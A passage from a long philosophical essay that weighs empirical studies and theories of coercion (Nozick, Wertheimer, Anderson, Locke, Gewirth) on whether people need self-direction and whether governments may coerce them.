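More individualist countries did better on every measure, even when Fischer and Boer held wealth constant. Wealth made no reliable difference once they held individualism constant. The table shows their estimates on a common scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores are worse. One unit of individualism is roughly one standard deviation, which is a typical distance between a country and the average.

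| Measure | Average score | Difference for one more unit of individualism, at equal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| General psychological distress | 17 | −2.9 |
| Anxiety at the moment of asking | 47 | −4.6 |
| Anxiety as a lasting trait | 49 | −3.3 |
| Emotional exhaustion at work | 37 | −4.1 |

General distress rose with individualism among the most collectivist countries, and the benefit of individualism levelled off among the most individualist ones. Fischer and Boer still concluded that giving people autonomy does more for their well-being than giving them money.

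The evidence is not strong enough to support that conclusion. The index measures the values that prevail in a country, not how many decisions people there make for themselves. One of its three ingredients, a scale that Ronald Inglehart derived from the World Values Survey, is based partly on a question about happiness, which may account for some of the correlation. Country averages are also a poor guide to individuals. People in individualist countries may be less distressed because the courts work and strangers can trust one another, which would benefit even people who rarely decide anything for themselves.

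Evidence that tracks countries over time is a little better. Fischer and Boer cite work by Inglehart and colleagues, who found that happiness had risen in 45 of the 52 countries with long enough records, and connected the rise with economic development, democracy and social tolerance. But these changes tend to happen together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from people having more say over their own lives.

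### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have asked what people will give up to decide for themselves. People usually keep a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would, so Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) designed an experiment that removed this reason. Participants could keep control of a project that affected both their own and a partner's earnings, or hand it over. Later, they put a value on the resulting gambles, with no decision attached. Most had kept control on terms that left them with gambles they themselves valued less than the alternative. FORRT's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Buffat and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in 2023.

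Freundt, Herz and Kopp used a simpler design in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). Each participant first made ten choices between two gambles. One gamble stayed the same, and after every choice a program adjusted the top prize of the other, until the participant seemed to like both equally. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles gains nothing by picking one herself, so if she cares only about results, she should pay nothing to do the picking.

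Of 1,422 online participants, 53.8 per cent would pay to choose for themselves, 27.1 per cent would pay to have another person choose for them, and 19.1 per cent would pay for neither. Those who wanted to choose gave up an average of 14 per cent of the gamble's expected value, and those who wanted someone else to choose gave up 9 per cent. Across all participants, the average price of keeping the choice was 5 per cent.

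Freundt and colleagues checked that participants were indifferent. Those who kept the choice took the unchanging gamble 49.3 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had tossed a coin. In a further experiment, participants could leave the choice to a coin toss instead of a person, and the average price of keeping it fell by about half. People seem to have been paying partly to avoid having someone else decide for them.

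The amounts were small (the average bonus was about £2), and choosing between gambles is very different from choosing a career. Still, the result bears on the theories of a person's good described earlier. On a desire theory, choosing is good for most of these people because they want it, and bad for a sizeable minority, who would rather not choose. On a hedonist theory, it depends on whether they enjoyed choosing, which we can't tell from their payments. Freundt and colleagues also point out that a person who pays to keep a choice might have been better off if someone else had picked a gamble for her without asking whether she wanted to choose.

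Some of the participants also filled in a questionnaire from self-determination theory. Their scores had almost no relation to what they would pay. So the psychologists' evidence that people who act willingly are happier and the economists' evidence that people like to choose can't simply be added together to make a stronger case for autonomy.

João Ferreira and colleagues ran experiments in France and Japan for *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) and found that people in both countries would pay for control. The only significant motive was a wish to rely on themselves, not a wish for power or for independence from others. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, tested large samples of the general population in nine countries. They found that a preference for choosing was widespread, but its strength differed greatly between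 countries. Its strength seemed to vary with how readily people accept hierarchy, although nine countries are too few to be sure. It did not vary with individualism, which Fischer and Boer had used as their measure of autonomy.

People also value other people's freedom. Ferreira and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries for *Freedom counts* (2025), asking them to compare sets of options as onlookers. An overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake, and most judged how free a person was largely by counting the options. Raz would reject that measure, because the man in the pit in his example has plenty of options but hardly any control over his life.

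### Too many options

Iyengar and Lepper (2000) cast doubt on the idea that adding options never does harm, which would follow if more options meant more freedom and more freedom meant a better life. They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop. More shoppers stopped when it held 24 jams than when it held 6, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one.

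Psychologists call this choice overload. Fischer and Boer describe the usual explanations: people have more information than they can handle, choosing one option means giving up other attractive ones, and afterwards people blame themselves for not finding the best one. These explanations are believable, but the effect is unreliable. When Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) pooled 50 experiments, the average effect of offering more options was close to zero, though it did harm in some experiments and helped in others. Fischer and Boer also found little sign of choice overload at the national level. It is therefore a weak argument for letting other people decide, and a shopper who feels overwhelmed can still ask the grocer to recommend a jam.

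### Conly's case for compulsion

A more serious argument starts from the mistakes people make in pursuing what they want. They underestimate their own risks, stay with whatever arrangement they already have, and give too much weight to the present. Suppose that quitting smoking would cause a woman 6 units of discomfort immediately and bring her 10 units of benefit later, and that she counts anything in the future at half its value. Today she compares 6 units of discomfort with 5 of benefit, so she keeps smoking. If she imagines quitting next month, both are in the future and she counts them as 3 and 5, so she sincerely plans to quit then. But when next month comes, the discomfort is immediate and counts as 6 again, so she may keep smoking for thirty years while always intending to stop.

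Sarah Conly, an American philosopher, builds on errors of this kind in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that philosophers have defended people's right to make their own mistakes because they overestimated how well people reason. If people are bad at choosing the means to their ends, and education seldom cures this, then leaving them alone does not help them get what they want. Conly doesn't think the state should tell people what to want. The smoker wants a long and healthy life, and a ban on cigarettes would give her more of what she already values, so the endorsement constraint does not rule it out. Conly also argues that compulsion does not insult people, because it treats them according to their real abilities.

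She would accept a rule only if the activity really conflicts with people's long-term aims, the rule works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and it is the most efficient way of getting the result. She would have governments ban cigarettes and make people save for retirement.

Seat-belt laws are the clearest example of a rule that meets these conditions. Hardly anyone who drives without a belt has decided that the comfort is worth the danger. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states before and after they passed such laws. Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points where the police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 where they could fine the driver only after a stop for something else. Deaths fell as more people wore belts. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence for some economists' prediction that drivers who felt safer would drive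 more carelessly and kill more pedestrians.

Seat-belt laws improved the lives of people who had not chosen to wear a belt, and some of those people are alive because of the threat of a fine. Coercion can therefore sometimes serve a person's good. Belts suit nearly everyone, so this also fits the careers example given earlier, in which a uniform rule did better than people's own judgement once it suited a large enough share of them.

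### How far the case extends

Lawmakers also make mistakes, and they have the same biases as everyone else. Cohen and Einav estimated that even seat belts saved considerably fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had assumed. Officials also have faults of their own. *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023) cites experiments in which some people paid for the power to decide what others received, and in which people who could limit others' options seemed to project their own tastes onto them. Conly can answer that her conditions rule out badly designed laws, but they do so only if someone applies them well, and the officials who apply them will often be the ones who wanted the law.

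People also differ more over most things than over seat belts. Some smokers have thought about it and would give up a few years of old age for the pleasure of smoking. A ban would work against their aims, and no official could easily distinguish them from the woman who keeps meaning to quit. People also differ in how much they want to choose, and over a quarter of the participants in the gambling experiment would pay to avoid it. This minority supports Conly less than it may seem to, because people who hand over a decision voluntarily have still decided who should make it, and forcing them to decide everything themselves would also be an imposition.

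Cohen and Einav counted deaths, which is reasonable for seat belts because drivers lose almost nothing by wearing them. A ban on mountaineering would also prevent deaths, and a study that counted only deaths would make the ban look like a success, even though some climbers would lose what they live for. No one knows how living under hundreds of rules would affect people, even if each rule were beneficial on its own. Mill and Humboldt predicted that people's judgement would weaken. A study of a single law can't test that prediction, and the fact that drivers got used to seat belts doesn't show whether it is true.

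### An average benefit

The evidence for autonomy concerns averages. Psychologists call a correlation of 0.5 large. If autonomy and well-being were correlated that closely, and both followed the usual bell-shaped distribution, two-thirds of the people in the more autonomous half of a population would also be in the happier half, but so would a third of the people in the less autonomous half. That is a substantial benefit if autonomy is the cause, but it does not make autonomy a strict precondition of doing well.

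One could still argue that people need some autonomy to do well, but at a much lower level. Nearly everyone who answers questionnaires about their autonomy has some, and even those with the lowest scores usually decide what to eat and whom to talk to. The surveys therefore can't rule out that anyone with no say over anything would do badly.

They also can't test Aristotle's version of the claim. He thought that a good life consists partly in using one's own reason, so he would not have accepted a high life satisfaction score as proof that someone was living well. A hedonist would accept it as good evidence, and so has reason to think that people usually benefit from choosing for themselves, but no reason to think that they always need to.

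## What counts as coercion, and what does it do to deliberation?

A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine and a pedestrian who hands her wallet to a gunman have both given in to a threat. Most people would call the robbery coercion but might hesitate over the fine. Robert Nozick tried to define exactly when one person coerces another in "Coercion" (1969), and philosophers have argued about his answer ever since. The claim that coercion does a special kind of harm depends on that debate, because its defenders have to identify something coercion does to people that bad luck, poverty and hard bargaining don't.

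### Nozick's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies Nozick's conditions to six. In plain words, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P wants to stop Q from doing something.
2. P gives Q a message about it.
3. The message is that if Q goes ahead, P will see to it that she likes the result less than if she had held back.
4. Q believes the message.
5. Q holds back.
6. Q holds back at least partly to avoid what P has threatened.

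An armed robbery can meet all six conditions. Suppose a gunman stops a woman in an alley and says he will shoot her unless she gives him her wallet. He makes the threat to stop her from keeping it. She can see the gun, so she believes him, and she hands over the wallet to save her life.

Small changes to the story affect whether it counts as coercion. If she refuses and he runs away, he has only attempted coercion. In an example from Kiener, she thinks the gun is fake but gives him the money out of pity, so he hasn't coerced her either. If he knocks her down and pulls the wallet out of her bag, he has used force, which Nozick's conditions don't cover.

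Most theorists agree with Nozick that a threat counts as coercion only if it succeeds. Some object that coercion is a technique, which a person can use without getting what he wants. If a robber threatens to kill a woman unless she hands over her wallet, whether she gives in may depend only on her mood that evening. Anyone interested in deliberation has a reason to side with the objectors, because even if the woman refuses, she has had to decide in a few seconds whether to risk her life for her wallet.

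### Threats, offers and baselines

Scott Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008) describes someone who owns a first edition of *On Liberty*, knows that a collector badly wants it, and "threatens" to keep it unless the collector pays an exorbitant price. This looks very much like what the gunman does, but hardly anyone would call it coercion.

The usual solution is to compare the proposal with a baseline, meaning how things would have stood without it. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the person likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. The gunman makes a threat because he will shoot the woman if she keeps her wallet, and people who keep their wallets don't normally get shot. The collector receives an offer because, if he keeps his money, he goes home without the book, as he would have anyway. The wording doesn't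 settle which it is, since a drug company could also say "your money or your life", as the Stanford Encyclopedia observes.

Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason says one day that he will not beat him tomorrow if, and only if, the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, because refusing brings only the beating he would have had anyway, but it is a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, because nobody should beat him at all.

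When the two baselines diverge, Nozick used whichever one the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave would rather live in a world without beatings, so the owner has threatened him. This is surely right, because a purely predictive baseline would imply that the more reliably a tyrant mistreats people, the more his demands count as offers. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should always matter. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills would seem to be coercing them.

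### Wertheimer on rights and Anderson on power

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which draws on American court decisions about contracts, plea bargains and consent, uses the moral baseline throughout. In his two-part test for coercion, P must propose to make Q worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and Q must have no reasonable choice except to give in. How much pressure is enough depends on what P demands. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but if the demand is to commit murder, taking the beating is a reasonable choice.

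Wertheimer's test explains why courts enforce some agreements and not others, but it has trouble with justified coercion. A police officer who tells an armed robber to drop his gun or she will shoot isn't proposing to violate his rights, so by this test she doesn't coerce him. Kiener notes that opponents of moralised definitions find this hard to accept, and they seem to be right, because the robber has as little choice as any victim of coercion. Also, if threats count as coercion only when they are wrong, we can't ask whether a particular act of coercion was justified.

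Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that an account of coercion should start from the coercer's power, rather than from the pressure the victim feels, as Nozick's followers do. On this account, coercion means using a large advantage in power to stop someone from doing a wide range of things, or threatening to do so. Killing, shackling and imprisoning people are the clearest examples.

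Anderson imagines that Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash his car with a sledgehammer. Under Nozick's conditions, this is coercion if Jones believes him and pays. But if Jones could easily have locked the car in a garage, called the police or retaliated, and paid anyway, Anderson would say that Smith hadn't coerced him. Threats work when the person threatened has no easy way out of this kind. A robber with a replica gun seems to be a counterexample, since he can't shoot anyone. Anderson replies that the robber free-rides on the reputation of robbers whose guns were real, and that the trick would soon stop working if most guns were replicas.

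The approach also explains why a small parking fine is coercive and a large penalty from a chess club is not. A member who stops caring about the club can ignore its penalty. But a driver who ignores the fine, whatever he cares about, will face larger fines and eventually officers who can seize his property or lock him up.

Anderson's account is less convincing about the victims of lesser powers. He treats blackmail over someone's ancestry or homosexuality as close to the central cases when exposure would endanger her, but finds blackmail over her own misconduct less interesting because she made herself vulnerable to it. That distinction may matter to a political philosopher, but it makes no difference to her deliberation, since she faces the same choice in either case.

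### Four hard cases

The accounts agree about the gunman but come apart elsewhere.

| Case | Nozick | Wertheimer | Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police carry a man into a cell | No | Not covered, since nobody has proposed anything | Yes |
| A rich man will pay for a child's surgery if the mother becomes his mistress | Only if he already owed her the help | Only if he already owed her the help | Not unless he used his power to put her in need |
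| An employer will dismiss a nurse who refuses unpaid work | Yes, if she gives in | Yes, if this would wrong her and she has no reasonable alternative | Only if the employer can largely shut her out of work |
| Neighbours shun people with unpopular opinions | No, if nobody makes a demand | Not usually, since they may choose their company | Only if somebody can impose the shunning at will |

The usual reason for excluding direct force from coercion is that a man whom the police carry into a cell doesn't act at all. Anderson answers that force and threats are generally parts of one activity. A prison, for example, holds people with walls and with penalties for trying to escape. It would be strange to say that a prisoner who stays put for fear of a longer sentence is coerced, but that one who can't reach the window is not.

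The mother's case comes from Joel Feinberg, who thought the rich man coerces her because she must either comply or suffer something unacceptable. David Zimmerman disagreed, holding that an offer coerces only if the person making it actively keeps the other from something better, as when an employer offers miserable wages while preventing people from finding work elsewhere. Anderson similarly distinguishes finding someone in a hole from pushing him in. Zimmerman's view seems preferable, because the rich man didn't cause the mother's poverty, and his offer gives her an option besides finding the money elsewhere or watching her child die. He exploits her, which may be just as bad. But if Zimmerman is right, a person can have as little real choice as the woman in the alley without anyone coercing her, so a shortage of acceptable options can't be what makes coercion special.

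The nurse expected to keep her job if she did the work in her contract, and most people would say she was entitled to. Dismissal would therefore leave her worse off on either baseline. Whether she has a reasonable alternative depends partly on whether another hospital is hiring. For Anderson, the threat is coercive only if her employer, alone or with a few others, controls the jobs she could do; he regards other economic threats as little more than inconveniences. This understates the harm, since changing jobs can cost months of pay. And if a dozen hospitals make the same demand without colluding, she has nowhere else to work, although none of them has the power that Anderson's account requires. Wertheimer's test has a different weakness. Someone who believes employers may set whatever terms they like will deny that the dismissal wrongs her, so people who disagree about labour rights will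 also disagree about whether this is coercion.

Mill wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought it often more effective than the law. Unless people have independent means, he argued, employers who won't hire them can do them as much harm as a jailer. Yet each neighbour who shuns someone is only choosing his own company, and Mill defended people's right to avoid those they dislike. The case for calling shunning coercion is stronger when someone controls it. When the elders of a community expel girls for seeking an education, they are backing a demand with a penalty, and the girls may have nowhere else to live.

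Kiener reports that some theorists have concluded there is no single concept of coercion. If someone threatens to break a man's window unless he kills his neighbour, the threat wrongfully interferes with him, but it wouldn't excuse the killing. So a definition that suits a court may not suit a philosopher who wants to know what threats do to people's choices. The wide definition works best for that purpose, because it includes both force and threats and leaves open whether they are wrong.

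### What a threat leaves intact and what it damages

The woman in the alley deliberates, and the gunman depends on it. His threat would not work on a baby, who could not weigh it. Thomas Aquinas and Thomas Hobbes both held that people who act from fear act voluntarily, and Hobbes also thought that a promise made to save one's life was binding unless the law said otherwise. One can reject his view of promises and still accept that the woman weighs her options and picks the better one.

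She loses the option of keeping both her wallet and her life. Misfortune also takes away options. Aristotle discusses a ship's captain who throws his cargo overboard because a storm has made it impossible to keep both cargo and ship. The captain and the woman may reason equally well.

The gunman, unlike the storm, has arranged the woman's options to get the decision he wants. If she offers him half the money, he can refuse, and if she looks towards the street, he can step in front of her, whereas a storm doesn't change course to block the captain's plans. The gunman is using the woman's reasoning to get what he wants, which is close to how the economist Friedrich Hayek defined coercion. She is no longer working out what to do with her evening or her money, only whether to meet his demand.

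Threats can also override the considerations that ought to decide a question. Once the nurse's manager threatens to ruin her reference, she still has her reasons for and against becoming a teacher, but the threat may outweigh them all, even though it has nothing to do with the merits of either career. She can still deliberate, but if she stays because of the threat, she isn't acting on the conclusion she would have reached without it, and neither she nor anyone else learns whether nursing was right for her.

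A large bonus for staying might do the same, though, and few people think bonuses are coercive. Brixel (2020), in *Freedom*, accepts the comparison and denies that coercion damages people's ability to set their own aims. In this view, a coerced action is unfree because the person does it merely as a means to something else and not for its own sake. Much paid work is then unfree in the same way, and Brixel gives the example of a spot-welder in the 1970s who pressed a button 12,288 times a shift for the money. Someone who wants to separate coercion from wages can reply that the nurse who turns down a bonus may still leave on the old terms, whereas the threat has taken those terms away. This difference is real, but it again depends on the baseline, and the reply is much weaker if the old terms were themselves unjust.

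A long-standing legal threat can narrow what people deliberate about without their ever feeling pressured. Anderson observes that hardly anyone in the West considers smoking opium and then decides against it because of the penalties. The option doesn't occur to most people, partly because states have suppressed it for generations. A questionnaire that measures autonomy by how free people feel wouldn't detect this. Losing the option may not matter in the case of opium, but it would be a serious loss if the forgotten option were a religion or a way of earning a living.

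Coercion also does more damage when it affects more of a person's life. A robbery takes the woman's wallet and perhaps her sense of safety, but she can still pursue most of what she cares about. Imprisonment interferes with nearly everything a person might pursue. The claim that coercion undermines something every good depends on is therefore plausible for the power to imprison or kill, but exaggerated for most single threats.

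### Can force change what people believe?

John Locke argued in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), in a passage quoted in Mack's *Locke on Toleration*, that the understanding can't be compelled to believe anything. He reasoned that the magistrate's power consists only in outward force, while true religion consists in "the inward persuasion of the mind", so prison and torture are useless for saving souls.

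Locke's premise is easy to test. If a gunman orders a woman to believe that Paris is in Spain, she can say that it is, even fervently, but she can't make herself believe it. His threat gives her a reason to want to believe it but no evidence that it's true.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, agreed in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690) that only reasons and arguments can properly persuade, but held that force can make people consider reasons they would otherwise have ignored out of laziness or prejudice. In this way, he wrote in *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691), force may do some service "indirectly and at a distance". For example, a court might order a drunk driver to attend a course on road deaths. He goes only to keep his licence, but the figures shock him and he changes his mind. His new belief comes from the evidence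 rather than from the court's threat, though he would never have looked at the evidence if the court had left him alone.

Locke replied that he couldn't see what service "at a distance" meant, unless it was what other people call an accident. His better objection was that the penalties Proast defended fell on all dissenters from the Church of England until they conformed, even those who had studied its doctrines for years, but spared people who attended its services without ever having considered those doctrines.

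Proast was right that a threat can sometimes start someone deliberating, and the argument against coercion has to allow for this. Locke's objection shows when it is likely. The drunk driver meets the court's demand by sitting through the course, whatever he concludes, so he has no reason to pretend. If he had to agree before he could drive again, the quickest way to get his licence back would be to say that he agreed. Mill expected the same of social intolerance, which "kills no one, roots out no opinions", but teaches people to disguise them. Rulers can also use force to keep arguments away from people, by burning books or jailing preachers. That may shape belief more effectively than any penalty for holding the wrong one, and Locke's point about the understanding doesn't rule it out.

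### The sense of agency under orders

Psychologists have studied whether people who act on orders feel that the action is theirs. In the first experiment in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), 60 female students worked in pairs. One woman in each pair sat at a keyboard. Pressing one key earned her 5p and either took that money from her partner or, in a smaller group, gave her partner a painful electric shock. Pressing another key earned nothing and did no harm. She chose freely for 60 trials, and for another 60 an experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press each time. The women then swapped roles.

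Each press set off a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the woman estimated the delay. Earlier research had found that people judge the delay to be shorter when they press a key deliberately than when somebody else pushes their finger down, so psychologists take a longer estimate as a sign that someone feels less in control. The average estimate was 370 milliseconds when the women chose freely and 437 when they followed orders, about the same as when the experimenter pushed their finger. It made no difference whether the order was to do harm or to refrain. In a second experiment, with 20 women, the averages were 366 and 425 milliseconds, and the brain's electrical response to the tone was weaker under orders. On average, these women said they had felt 87 per cent responsible when they chose freely and 35 per cent when they followed orders.

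Although their title refers to coercion, Caspar and colleagues describe no penalty for refusing. The women were therefore obeying but not coerced on Nozick's conditions. Nor were they coerced on Anderson's account, because the experimenters had no power to enforce anything. A real threat might weaken the sense of agency further, or it might strengthen it, since a person who has to choose between two evils may feel the choice keenly.

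The free choices also always came before the orders, so the women's estimates may have drifted as they got tired. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, addressed this problem by randomly assigning people to start with free choices or with orders. In their online experiment in the Netherlands, they played recorded orders and told participants that they were taking money from another player, who was fictitious. Estimates were again longer under orders, but only by about 21 milliseconds (370 against 348), and the researchers didn't check whether participants believed in the other player. Caspar's group found the effect again in *Only giving orders?* (2018), where the people who gave the orders showed no stronger sense of agency to make up for the loss in those who obeyed. *Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025) reports the effect in both civilians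 and officer cadets.

The effect of orders on these estimates therefore looks fairly reliable, but it is much less clear that the estimates measure a sense of agency. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, made voluntary and passive movements equally predictable and found that people no longer judged the gap to be shorter after voluntary ones. Kong and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from prediction and from how the brain combines sensations, not from intention. *Method matters* (2026) adds that online results like the Dutch ones may depend on the procedure. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), people's estimates suggested less agency when they disobeyed an order than when they obeyed it. The evidence for this was weak, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the measure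 worked as its users suppose.

The remaining evidence is what people say about themselves. The gap between 87 and 35 per cent is very large, but people who have just given someone electric shocks have a motive to blame the experimenter, which is why psychologists wanted an indirect measure. Participants in the Dutch study had less to excuse, and they too reported much less autonomy under orders. When they could choose for themselves, those who had started with orders also felt less free than those who had started with free choices (4.9 against 7.0 on the same scale). With about twenty people in each group, this is only weak evidence, but it fits Humboldt's prediction that people who get used to direction find it harder to do without.

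## Does the need for self-direction forbid governments to coerce?

One person's need does not automatically give anyone else a duty. A sprinter who wants to win needs her rivals to run slower than she does, but they do not wrong her by running faster. So even if people need to direct their own lives and coercion stops them, we need a further argument to show that others must not coerce them. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made the most determined attempt to supply one in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He tried to show that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, accept that all agents have a right to freedom.

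### From a purpose to a right

Gewirth argued from the agent's own point of view. If the nurse applies for a teaching course, he would ask what she has to accept merely because she is trying to achieve something. Pomona College's *Gewirth’s Argument* (2019), a handout for an ethics course, sets out his reasoning in numbered lines. The main ones are:

1. I do something for a purpose.
2. My purpose is good.
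3. Freedom and well-being are goods that I can't do without.
4. I must therefore have them.
5. I have a right to each of them, so other people ought at least not to interfere.
6. I have these rights because I am an agent with purposes.
7. Every other agent with purposes has the same rights.
8. I ought to respect other people's rights as well as my own.

In line 2, "good" means only that the agent thinks the purpose worth achieving, so even a burglar thinks his burglary good. Line 3 covers whatever people need for almost any purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice, which violence, coercion and deception can prevent. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health and food. The next is whatever keeps a person's abilities from shrinking, such as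 not being a victim of theft or broken promises. The highest is whatever expands those abilities, such as education, income and self-esteem.

The proof of line 5 works by contradiction. Suppose the nurse denies that others ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone. Then she accepts that they may interfere, and therefore that she may go without freedom and well-being. But she already accepted in line 4 that she must have them.

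Line 6 has a similar proof. If she claimed the rights only because she was a qualified nurse, she would have to admit that she would have none without that qualification. But she would still be an agent without it, and an agent has to claim the rights. Being an agent must therefore be enough for her to have the rights, and so for everyone else.

Strictly, Gewirth concluded only that every rational agent must *accept* that all agents have these rights. He thought this made no practical difference, because people can have no better reason to follow a principle than that rejecting it would be self-contradictory.

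Alasdair MacIntyre attacked the move from line 4 to line 5 in *After Virtue* (1981). He agreed that an agent must want freedom and well-being, but denied that this commits her to claiming a right to them. If she claims a right because she has some characteristic, she must grant the same right to everyone who shares it, whereas saying that she needs something does not yet imply anything about what others ought to do. MacIntyre added that rights make sense only where a society has rules that establish them. Without such rules, claiming a right would be like presenting a cheque where nobody had invented money.

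The point about societies is the weaker of the two. A slave could resent his treatment and think that his master ought to stop, even if nobody around him had any notion that slaves could have rights. But the logical point is strong. In an old example, two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can keep only one afloat. Each needs it to live, yet each can consistently think that the other does nothing wrong by grabbing it. When a sailor says "I must have it", he is expressing how badly he needs the plank, and it doesn't follow that anyone else must let him have it.

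### Can Gewirth's argument be saved?

The English philosopher Bernard Williams developed the objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), and Beyleveld defends Gewirth against him in *Williams’ False Dilemma*. Beyleveld uses two agents, Albert and Brenda, who each want freedom because they have purposes of their own. Williams agreed that if being an agent gave Albert a right, it would give Brenda one too, but he denied that it gave Albert a right. Albert need not care whether Brenda's purposes succeed, so her reason for wanting freedom is not in itself a reason for him to do anything.

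Beyleveld replies that the argument does not depend on what Albert happens to want. Anyone who pursues an end ought to take the necessary means or give up the end. Albert therefore ought to defend his freedom for as long as he wants to go on acting. The reason is simply that he is an agent, so Brenda ought to defend hers too. Beyleveld concludes that Albert must recognise Brenda's will as the authority over what happens to her person, and that he replaces her will with his own if he ties her up.

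Beyleveld considers an objection to this. If an earthquake made it impossible for Brenda to defend her freedom, it would no longer be true that she ought to defend it. So perhaps Albert can tie her up and simply stop thinking that she ought to defend herself. Beyleveld answers that Brenda's authority over herself would then depend on Albert's will, which is incoherent. That is a good answer if Albert has already accepted that she has an authority he must respect. But he seems to have accepted only that she has good reason to resist him, and he can accept that and still tie her up, just as one sailor can think that the other has every reason to fight for the plank and still fight him for it.

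Williams also argued that if needing freedom gave Albert a right to it, then wanting his projects to succeed should give him a right to their success, which is absurd. Beyleveld replies convincingly that Albert merely happens to have those projects, whereas he needs freedom for any project at all. Williams further pointed out that Albert could decline to make any rule, and regard interference as neither permitted nor forbidden. Beyleveld thinks that someone who must oppose interference cannot be neutral about it. But a person can oppose something without thinking it wrong, as the sailors again show.

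Gewirth's argument therefore probably fails against a consistent egoist. It works better against people who already believe that others' needs matter. Beyleveld notes that if Albert, for whatever reason, gives Brenda's need for freedom the same weight he must give his own, he must grant her the same rights. Most people think other people's basic needs count, and a government that claims to act for its citizens can hardly deny it.

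### Rights that protect the possibility of self-direction

The American philosophers Douglas Rasmussen and Douglas Den Uyl start from an Aristotelian account of the good rather than from agency alone. They hold that to live well is to flourish as a human being, that flourishing differs greatly from person to person, and that nobody can flourish without self-direction. They define self-direction modestly, as using one's reason and judgement to understand one's surroundings, make plans and act. They distinguish it from autonomy in Mill's or Kant's sense. Even a farmer's son who inherits his father's fields directs himself by their standard, so they avoid the objection that only some cultures prize autonomy.

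Different ways of flourishing create a political problem, because one legal system has to govern people whose good lives have little in common. A law that promoted scholarship would favour scholars over athletes. Rasmussen and Den Uyl's solution is for the law to protect only the possibility of self-direction, which every form of flourishing requires. They call the rights to life, liberty and property "metanorms", norms that make it possible to live morally among other people but don't specify how to do it well. Tosi's review of their book *The Perfectionist Turn* explains the idea with baseball. A batter can obey all the rules and still play badly, because the rules aren't meant to improve his swing.

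In a Reason Papers symposium (2021) on Rasmussen and Den Uyl's later book *The Realist Turn*, the philosopher Eric Mack criticised the way they ground these rights. Mack also believes in natural rights, but he thinks each person has them because she has ends of her own and does not exist for other people's purposes. He suspected that Rasmussen and Den Uyl had turned rights into tools for producing a certain kind of social order.

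Mack showed what is wrong with this by imagining two men in a wilderness that nobody owns or governs. Tom is painting a hunting scene on a rock and needs something red for the blood of a wounded animal. When John wanders by, Tom slits his throat. If rights exist to solve the problems of a political order, Mack argued, then Tom has not violated John's rights, because the wilderness has no such order. Rasmussen and Den Uyl could say that murder is no way for Tom to flourish, but the murder is wrong mainly because of what it does to John.

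Mack also asked how they decide which conflicts a law should prevent. Someone who opens a second hair salon near the only one in town comes into conflict with its owner, but nobody thinks the law should stop her. The natural explanation is that she violates nobody's rights. But if we have to know people's rights before we can tell which conflicts matter, we can't discover their rights by asking which rules would prevent those conflicts. Third, Mack complained that a rule designed for people trying to perfect themselves isn't neutral towards people who would rather have someone look after them or tell them how to live.

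In the same symposium, Rasmussen and Den Uyl answered that the rights they defend protect everyone's possibility of self-direction, whether or not people use it well. This seems a fair reply to the third complaint, since someone who wants orders can still choose whose orders to follow. To the question about conflicts, they replied that even before we have particular rules, we know that rights must secure areas of self-direction that everyone can have at once. The details depend on custom, precedent and common sense, and philosophers can't work them out by theory alone. This reply explains why the law shouldn't ban the second salon, but it doesn't settle harder questions, such as who owns a river.

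On the case of Tom and John, they said that Mack had misread them. In their view, rights concern relations between people, so nobody exercises them alone, but they apply as soon as two people meet, even without a government or an agreement. Tom's act is already wrong, and a law against murder would only make this explicit.

This deals with the wilderness but not with the deeper question of why John's need binds Tom. Rasmussen and Den Uyl hold that each person's flourishing is good for that person, and that no flourishing is good in general. They answer that Tom, as a moral being, is committed to the practice of morality and can't take it away from others. This is close to Beyleveld's claim about Albert and Brenda, and an egoist can resist it in the same way. Mack's account locates the duty correctly, but it does so by assuming from the start that people aren't there for others to use.

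### Are force and mind opposites?

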